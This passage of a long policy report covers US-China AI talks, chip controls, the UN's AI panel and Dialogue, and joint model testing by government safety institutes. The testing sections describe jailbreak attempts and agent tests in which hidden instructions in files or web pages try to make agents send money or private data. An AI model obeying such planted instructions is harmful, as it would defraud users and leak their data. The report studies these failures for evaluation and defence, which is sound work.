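| Tests show that a two-sided race is more dangerous | Both race: 1.5 instead of 2 | 33% |
| An incident channel makes a two-sided race safer | Both race: 2.5 instead of 2 | 60% |
| A lone racer wins a decisive lead | Lone racer: 5 instead of 3 | Never |
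| A decisive lead, with an even chance of detection | Lone racer: 3.5; restrained side: 1.5 | 50% |

An incident channel that provides good warnings makes racing less dangerous, which slightly weakens the case for stopping. The channel is still worth having, because two states that are racing anyway get 2.5 each with good warnings and only 2 without them. But a successful channel would not necessarily lead to joint limits.

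The example is simplified. Companies do much of the racing, and some of their leaders have called for a slowdown. The United States is ahead, so the two sides' payoffs differ. Governments also choose repeatedly. If a state that cheats once faces a permanent race afterwards, restraint can hold even with a payoff of 5, provided each government values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. That threat doesn't deter cheating if a single victory settles the contest, and some people in Washington and Beijing may expect very advanced AI to do that.

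Nobody knows the real numbers, but officials' statements give some idea of what they believe. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If the administration sees a lone lead as worth 5, it will not accept limits because of better dialogue. It would need strong evidence that holding the lead is dangerous, or some way to detect Chinese cheating.

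### Chip controls and rented computing power

American export controls limit which advanced AI chips Chinese companies can buy. According to Bessent, the most advanced chip available to them under licence is Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. He said Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). It took effect on the day the presidents met. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business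 Times, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to rented chips overseas.

China could reasonably ask why it should discuss restraint with a government that is trying to hold back its whole AI industry. It also has reason to use the safety talks as leverage. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls. American officials may therefore suspect that China will want concessions on chips in return for any offer on safety.

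Supporters of the controls reply that a larger lead gives American developers room to delay a dangerous model without being overtaken, and that fewer chips in China may mean fewer dangerous models there. This argument works only if the companies use the lead to slow down. If they use it to go faster, China sees the United States as racing and expects less restraint from it in future.

The practical approach is to hold separate talks on export controls and international regulation, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends. The paper proposes starting the AI dialogue with a short list of narrowly defined risks that specialists can treat as technical problems, and leaving red lines and limits on releases until the two sides have built some trust.

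The Shenzhen meeting suggests that this separation can work for modest cooperation. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety on the day the new rule took effect. The separation would be much harder to maintain in talks about joint limits on development, because China would probably see a freeze as locking in the American lead. Pressure for stricter controls is also growing in Washington. As of 3 December, Congress was considering them for its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

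### Copying, cyberattacks and mistrust

American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI made this accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. Distillation takes fewer resources than stealing weights and is harder to stop, because the copier can pose as an ordinary customer. A copied model may keep the original's abilities but lose its safeguards.

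This dispute gives American officials good reason to be careful about what they share. A detailed account of how an unreleased model behaves could help a competitor. A method for testing whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent carries much less risk, because it measures a danger without explaining how to build a better product. Some test questions contain dangerous knowledge and would have to stay secret.

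Cyberattacks are a stronger objection. Bessent says attackers are already using Chinese models, and the United States has long accused the Chinese state of hacking American networks. American officials might well question the point of discussing defences with the suspected attacker. But hostile states are also the most likely to misread an accident. One speaker warned, in a speech published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, that governments could mistake cyber incidents involving AI for deliberate escalation.

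The two governments can limit what they discuss. Teng, an expert quoted by China Daily, suggested keeping to shared dangers such as AI-enabled cybercrime, attacks by non-state groups and threats to critical infrastructure. Criminals who use AI to rob banks threaten both countries, and neither has to reveal its own cyber weapons to help stop them. The hardest case is a government that launches an attack and reports it as an accident. A channel for reporting incidents can't rule this out, but it could require evidence with every report, such as records of what the AI agent did. A false report would then take some effort to fabricate and could be exposed later.

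A general lack of trust underlies these disputes. *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026) described each country as seeing the other as the problem. Some former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that this is a reason to talk, because safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They are probably right, but Chinese officials will learn about American weaknesses in the same meetings. The talks are worth holding if both sides gain more from avoiding accidents than they lose by being better understood, which is very likely the case for the narrow subjects on Bessent's agenda.

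### How good is the hotline comparison?

Some commentators have likened the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. The link was a teleprinter, and operators on both sides tested it every hour. The leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their navies were doing.

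The comparison is right about the most important point, which is that two governments do not need to trust each other to prefer accurate messages to guesses. Washington and Moscow were bitter rivals, and neither gave up any weapons to get the link, but both were safer for having it.

AI is harder in other respects. The Soviet and American governments controlled their own missiles and would have known about a launch. Private companies control most frontier models and may know that a model has escaped long before any government does. A missile also has a visible origin, while investigators may need weeks to trace a cyberattack to a model, and longer to work out whether anyone ordered it.

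An incident channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary. China has also suspended military talks to protest against American policy on Taiwan. If it treats the incident channel as a favour that it can withdraw, the channel will fail in the kind of crisis it is meant for.

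A less famous agreement is a better model because it specified which events had to be reported. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The US-China channel so far resembles the 1963 link without the hourly tests, and it carries no comparable duty to report incidents.

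### The Miami summit

Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will have to divide their attention between AI and trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that the governments still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side. George Chen, a consultant who spoke to Ng, expected both sides to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, which would show results and build trust.

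Neither government appears to have announced any AI agreement for Miami. Bessent says he is approaching the summit with "a very realistic point of view". The presidents could make progress there without settling the argument over chips. They could name the officials who will answer messages on the incident channel, publish a short list of events to report and set a date for a first test message. Xi could also say publicly whether he agrees with Bessent's account of the military promise.

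## What can the United Nations contribute?

Talks between Washington and Beijing leave out almost every other government. The United Nations can include the rest by giving all governments a common scientific assessment of AI and a yearly meeting to discuss it. The UN has no power to test models or set rules for the companies that build them, and the United States opposes its involvement. The UN's two new AI bodies met together for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. The scientists warned of catastrophic harm, but the points of agreement the chairs recorded were mainly about access, skills and human rights.

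### How the UN got its two AI bodies

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023, and a year later it proposed an independent scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes how governments took up both ideas in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital technology attached to the wider Pact for the Future.

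Governments took another 11 months to agree on how the two bodies would work. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly, in which each of the UN's 193 members has one vote, adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, meaning that no country asked for a vote. The United States could have asked for one. At the same meeting it asked for a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

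The first body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people to the Assembly, which appoints them. He must consider expertise, geography and gender balance. No country or employer may have more than two members, UN staff may not serve, and members must disclose any interests that could affect their independence. Secretary-General António Guterres chose from more than 2,600 candidates.

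The panel publishes one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add shorter briefs on particular themes. It summarises existing research and has no right to demand data from companies. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can tell governments that a safeguard often fails, but it should not tell them to ban the models that rely on it.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups attend. Two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Camelli and de Mooij describe the format as "non-negotiating", because delegates exchange views and do not draft treaties.

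The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance may deal only with civilian AI, and the General Assembly gave neither any new money. It asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. If the panel depends on these contributions, it could take money from companies whose products it assesses, a risk that disclosure reduces but does not remove.

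### Why the United States voted no

The United States opposed all multilateral AI governance at a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the UN formally launched the Dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. On 12 February 2026, the United States forced a vote on the panel's members, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained and 72 countries did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported.

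Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said helped manage a leading state bank. Two of the 40 experts Guterres proposed were from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

The American representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that she urged the UN to stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that, in her view, will decide economic and strategic competition. Eight days later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He warned against "bureaucracies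 and centralized control", according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

The charge that these two bodies already overreach is weak. The panel can only summarise research, the Dialogue cannot adopt rules, and the UN Charter lists cooperation on economic and social problems among the organisation's purposes. The concern that they could lead to overreach later makes more sense, because in a forum where every state has one vote, countries with no frontier developers could write expectations for American companies and later try to turn them into law.

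In November 2026 the Trump administration got some evidence for this worry. Russia introduced a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian AI for development, and a General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the EU objected that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun, while Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate processes.

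Far more states joined the United States in voting no in November than in February. But most of them support the panel and the Dialogue, and some voted against the Russian text partly to protect the terms agreed in 2025. The vote is therefore better evidence that any state can use the UN's AI work for its own diplomacy than that most governments share Washington's view of that work.

### What the panel found

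The panel chose Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as its chairs. It produced a preliminary report in under five months, about a week before the Dialogue opened. According to UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*, the panel warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI systems acting by themselves or from people misusing them. It also found that AI was advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt.

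According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. It also found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for the rest of the world, including the other 191 UN members.

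Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) highlights the lack of robust ways to evaluate autonomous agents. The panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide and found that most governance was voluntary and took place inside companies. It also covered harms that are already common, including sexual deepfakes and severe mental health problems linked to flattering chatbots.

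The panel identified the central difficulty, which is that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The chairs declined to take the natural next step of recommending which precautions to take early, arguing that this would politicise the evidence. They were probably right, since the panel answers to an Assembly that includes the United States, China and Russia, and almost any list of policies would alienate some of them. But someone else then has to propose the precautions, and the Dialogue was the obvious place to do it.

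Little of this was new to specialists, but who had asked for it mattered more than its novelty. Governments from every region had appointed these scientists by a public vote, so a minister from Senegal or Pakistan could not easily dismiss the warning as the view of a club of rich countries. Several participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the panel had moved the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building into safety and security.

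### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later put attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other figures vary widely. On the first day, the Estonian chair told reporters that there were more than 4,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a total of over 4,200 from more than 170 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 from over 100 countries.

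The chairs' figures are probably the best, because the organisers published them after the event. Even the lowest count is more than three times the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley declaration.

In his opening speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres proposed a stronger safety agenda than most governments have adopted. He asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also proposed a pledge under which companies would test any AI system that children can reach, stop it from generating sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person. He promised recommendations for a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power.

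The United States had voted against the panel but still wanted to be represented. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who talked about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the United States as absent or peripheral, but since it sent a representative, only "peripheral" is accurate.

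China speaks warmly of the UN but seems to prefer forums it controls. It had told the Assembly in February that the panel should treat capacity-building as a "core issue". A Chinese government institute launched its appeal for pooled model testing at the UN's nearby AI for Good summit that week, but China kept its main announcements for its own conference in Shanghai ten days later.

American companies were less reserved than their government. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic joined a new commission alongside heads of state and UN officials. It held its first meeting on 8 July and made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority.

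### How much of it was about safety?

Safety was one topic among several in the resolution and in the Geneva programme, and it was missing from the areas of agreement in the chairs' summary:

| Stage | Topics mainly about safety | Topics mainly about access, capacity or rights |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/325 (seven topics) | One: safe, secure and trustworthy systems | Three: capacity gaps, human rights, open-source software and models |
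| Geneva programme (four themes) | One: safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Three: opportunities, AI divides, human rights |
| Chairs' areas of convergence (four) | None | Three: AI for development, AI divides, human rights and children |

Two of the resolution's other topics are mixed or procedural, and a third, on transparency and human oversight, is partly about safety. On the last of their four areas, cooperation itself, the chairs concluded that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

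The wording of the four areas also supports this. In the text reproduced in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the word "risks" appears once and "harms" once, in a passage on children. The text does not contain the word "safety" or mention loss of control, biological weapons or cyberattacks. Delegates discussed safe and trustworthy AI in a dedicated session, but the chairs evidently did not find enough agreement there to list it.

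Governments put capacity-building ahead of safety in the consultations before the meeting, which helps to explain this. Camelli and de Mooij cite UN figures showing that more than 150 countries have none of the computing hubs that AI depends on. A health minister in such a country may reasonably worry more about going without good AI than about a model escaping from a laboratory in California.

Capacity-building and safety also overlap more than the ranking suggests. A government with no technical staff cannot recognise an AI-assisted attack on its power grid, let alone warn its neighbours. Training a few dozen people in each country to do this would build capacity and improve safety. The chairs came close to this point when they called for building "capacity, not access alone", but they meant the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI in general.

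### Is the UN the right place?

The best argument for the UN is that no other body has such broad membership. The panel found that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. These countries build no frontier models but share the risks from them. They may see rules they had no part in writing as a way to protect rich countries' companies, and they will have little reason to enforce them.

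These countries were at least able to present their views in Geneva. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Costa Rica made one of the most practical suggestions, that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House takes this to mean shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, incident reports that different systems can read, and tests in many languages. None of this requires a country to own a frontier laboratory or give up control of its laws, and common incident reports would help everyone.

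However, having a voice in the Dialogue does not yet bring influence. The Dialogue makes no decisions, so the Costa Rican idea did not become one. Chatham House is hopeful about the "Dialogue of Dialogues", a plan to link existing initiatives that is named after the closing session. It concedes that the plan cannot bind the United States or China, and expects it to work best among other countries. This is a real limit because those two countries have about 90% of the largest machines.

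The chairs wrote the July summary themselves, so it did not need the consensus that is usually blamed for weak UN texts. No government could veto it, but none had to endorse it either. The summary was still cautious, probably because the chairs had to claim agreement among 163 delegations. In January, Camelli and de Mooij had proposed that the UN use its first two Dialogues to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, but the four areas include nothing like it.

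The UN's slowness is a stronger objection. Almost 22 months passed between the Global Digital Compact and the first Dialogue, and the second will come ten months after that. If agents kept improving at the pace the panel reported, their capacity on software tasks would grow 2.7 to 5.7 times in those ten months. UN arms talks are even slower. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing in November 2026 to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The scientists did not cause the delay, since they needed only a few months. The resolution already allows the panel to publish a short brief between meetings if something alarming happens.

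Governments probably agreed to the Dialogue in 2025 only because it excluded military AI. For some purposes, the exclusion matters little. Companies sell frontier models as civilian products, so the UN can discuss how to test them or report accidents without discussing weapons. The exclusion matters more in a crisis, when a government might mistake an escaped AI agent for a military attack, because the Dialogue may not discuss how armed forces should use AI or respond to it. Guterres told delegates that AI "does not respect that line" between civilian and military uses, since the same models and chips are already on the battlefield.

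The Dialogue avoids some awkward subjects even when its mandate allows them. Aneja and Gupta found that domestic surveillance was largely missing, although it is a civilian use of AI and a human rights problem. One likely reason is that many of the participating governments carry out such surveillance.

The UN performs two of the five functions of cooperation. It holds a meeting that nearly every country attends, and it has a scientific panel whose members serve until February 2029. It does no joint testing and runs no warning line, and its members have not agreed on common rules for frontier developers. The UN could help with incident warning by agreeing on a standard report and asking each country to name someone to receive it. This modest step would cost little and would include countries left out of a warning line between Washington and Beijing.

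### What happens in 2027

The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as its chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit at which ministers promised to work on thresholds for severe risk, so at least one chair represents a government that knows the subject well.

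They have a harder job than their predecessors. Under Resolution 79/325, they must hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Governments did not have to accept a text in Geneva, but this time they will, and the November vote suggests that they will fight over it. For AI safety, the main question is whether the priorities will include severe risks at all. The panel will present its next annual report, but the three briefs it plans to publish before then are on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

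A lack of money could keep the poorest countries away from the second Dialogue. Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured the resources for developing countries to take part properly. A few rich governments could solve this problem with travel grants, which would cost much less than Guterres's proposed fund.

The UN will also have a new Secretary-General after Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. Chatham House points out that his successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but could give it less priority. No Dialogue is scheduled after May, and the Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. More than 500 of the written submissions before the Geneva meeting asked for the process to continue, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent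 call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

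## Do governments still test and study advanced AI together?

Governments still test and study advanced AI together, but less ambitiously than they planned in 2024. A network of safety institutes with ten members, including the United States, has published three joint testing exercises. None checked whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon, and the network has since turned to writing guidance. The *International AI Safety Report* continues, with an expert from China on its advisory panel, but the US government declined to back the 2026 edition.

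### The institute network and its new name

Institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) says they wanted to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". The network still has the same ten members.

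At a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, hosted by CAISI for the United States, the members dropped "safety" from their group's name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

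It is less clear how active the Americans have been since February 2026. The British institute still listed the United States as a member when the network met in Seoul in July, but did not say who attended. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, so it may have had little to contribute.

The UK had already renamed its body the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, when ministers told it to focus on crime and national security rather than bias and free speech. Canada and Singapore kept "safety" in their institutes' names. The UK's change made little difference to AISI's work on severe risks. In April 2026, AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

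The network's joint work changed more. It ran all three exercises before changing its name, and two of them tested whether models would do harmful things. Since then, the members have mostly published advice on measuring what models can do, and they describe the purpose as building trust and encouraging adoption. The new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, but it also suits a narrower programme.

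### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on school maths problems and reading questions, some of which had no answer. The American institute also tested it in 14 languages. The institutes knew the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they wanted to find out whether three governments could run the same test and get the same result.

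At first they could not. On the maths problems, Singapore's score was 89.9%, more than five percentage points below the American one, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and found two causes. Their software picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. With those differences removed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The final results appear in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

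| Institute | Maths (% correct) | Reading (F1 score, %) | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The F1 score combines how much of the right answer the model gives with how little it adds that is wrong. The British and American scores differed by more than nine points because the American team had spent more time finding instructions that brought out the model's best performance, a process specialists call elicitation. A low score may therefore show only that the tester spent too little effort on elicitation.

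Governments that want a shared threshold also need to agree on how to run the test and how much effort to put into elicitation. For example, if governments had agreed to require extra safeguards for any model that scored above 90% in maths, the same model would have needed them in the United States but not, at first, in Singapore.

### Ten languages and a disagreement about hair

Singapore led the second exercise, whose results came out in June 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime and intellectual property, along with jailbreaks,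 which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people fluent in the language then checked its verdicts. The human reviewers found that one model answered acceptably 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The institutes did not reveal which model got which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where they were weaker in English. Jailbreaks got past the safeguards most often, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

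The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu cases and 10.6% of Mandarin cases. The most common disagreements were over responses in which the model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and recommended legal advice. The automated judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user.

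Governments can use identical software and still disagree about what counts as harm, and some of these disagreements have no technical solution. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some requests that were meant to be malicious no longer counted as malicious.

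The comparison between languages is only a rough guide, because the institutes did only one run per language and had few reviewers. The finding about automated judges is more useful. A government that tests only in English, or relies entirely on a model to grade the results, will miss failures that affect people elsewhere.

### Testing agents

The network published its third joint testing exercise at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). This time the institutes tested AI agents, again without the United States. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other hacking.

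For the first strand, Singapore ran two models through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. In some tasks, the user openly asked for help with a crime, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data, which the agent had to ignore. In a third group, the request was innocent but risky, such as sending information to a contact when two people had the same name, and the agent could pass by asking which person the user meant.

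In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report average pass rates of 46% for the larger, closed-weight model and 23% for the smaller, open-weight one. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless request or misusing its tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks broke down. The low pass rates therefore reflect both dangerous behaviour and incompetence. The distinction matters because an agent too incompetent to commit fraud today may succeed after an upgrade. The two automated judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

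AISI led the hacking strand and ran the tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia. They gave two open-weight models puzzles that require breaking into a system or decoding a file to find a hidden string of text. One set, Cybench, has 40 professional-level puzzles, and the other, Intercode, has 79 easier ones. With the basic instructions, the better model solved about 68% of Intercode and 11% of Cybench, and the other model solved 57% and 8%.

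The institutes then changed one setting at a time to find out what affects a score:

- The choice of puzzles mattered most. Rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and neither did removing one tool, because the agents usually found a way round the loss.
- Raising the randomness of the output made one model worse. It tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%.
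- Doubling one model's allowance of text barely helped it on Cybench, even though it had run out of text in about 81% of its failures. It was mostly repeating itself.
- On about half the Intercode puzzles, a model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. A tester who tried once could have reached either conclusion.

Faults in the tests also affected the scores. The instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The search was crude, and a stronger agent might have worked around many of the faults. Still, errors like these make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

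The US government did contribute to the hacking tests, because the institutes used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built. Publishing test software is a modest way to cooperate, but other governments can use the software without waiting for the US to send staff.

### What the July 2026 guidance covers

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said the UK would publish best practice on evaluating models at the network's July meeting. The guidance appeared on schedule. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first guidance document and says that members, companies and civil society groups met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference.

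*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for evaluators who are independent of the developer. It recommends that they decide what to measure before they start, check that the test can still distinguish between the best models, and consider whether a model saw the questions during training. It also recommends that they record every change to the prompts and compare a sample of automated marks with human ones. Much of this advice would have prevented the problems in the three exercises. The paper draws heavily on a draft from the US agency NIST, so American methods still shape the network's work.

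The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, studies of whether a model helps people do things they could not do before, or how to interpret results. Governments need these to judge severe risks. A company could follow all the advice and still not know whether its model would help a novice make a pathogen.

Beginning with the easier material was reasonable, and members say agents will get particular attention next. But the third exercise had already studied agents a year earlier. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that AISI went further alone in October 2026, with technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate frontier models.

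Members also have not agreed on how much to keep secret. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points of agreement, including that others should in principle be able to repeat a test, but leaves open what evaluators should share. Canada's institute has since suggested a sensible compromise in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous questions about weapons or hacking. The network would still need a secure way for governments to exchange those questions.

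### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises published research and does not test models. The UN's climate panel inspired its organisers, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, led more than 30 writers on the 2026 edition, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers.

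Specialists review early drafts of each part. The combined draft then goes to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of government nominees. 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one panel member, according to Bengio and colleagues. The nominees give only technical comments, so no government can veto a finding.

The UK supports much of this work with staff time. AISI provides a secretariat, with help from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The UK government (2025) agreed to continue this support until the report had a suitable long-term international home.

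In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they had started publishing shorter updates between editions of the International AI Safety Report. Two came out in late 2025. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the second update, on safeguards and risk management, found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that nobody knew how well the frameworks worked.

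In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI was improving quickly but unevenly, that evidence of criminal and hostile use was growing, and that AI had become harder to test reliably before release. They thought progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at the same pace or accelerate sharply. They reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure was badly out of date by December 2026, which supports the case for updates, though the warning about testing has held up better.

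The British and Indian technology ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The US Commerce Department was among the backers of the 2025 edition. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, said the United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to support the final version. The United States gave no public reason.

The loss to the science was small because researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton still helped write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. The political loss was larger, because American officials can now dismiss the findings more easily. Other governments still use the report as a reason to meet. In June 2026, policy specialists discussed it at the British High Commission in Ottawa, where one said that people at American AI companies doubted their own government's reliability,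 according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

Yoshua Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 International AI Safety Report to emerging risks from the most advanced AI. They left out subjects such as copyright and the environment to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel.

### The Singapore Consensus

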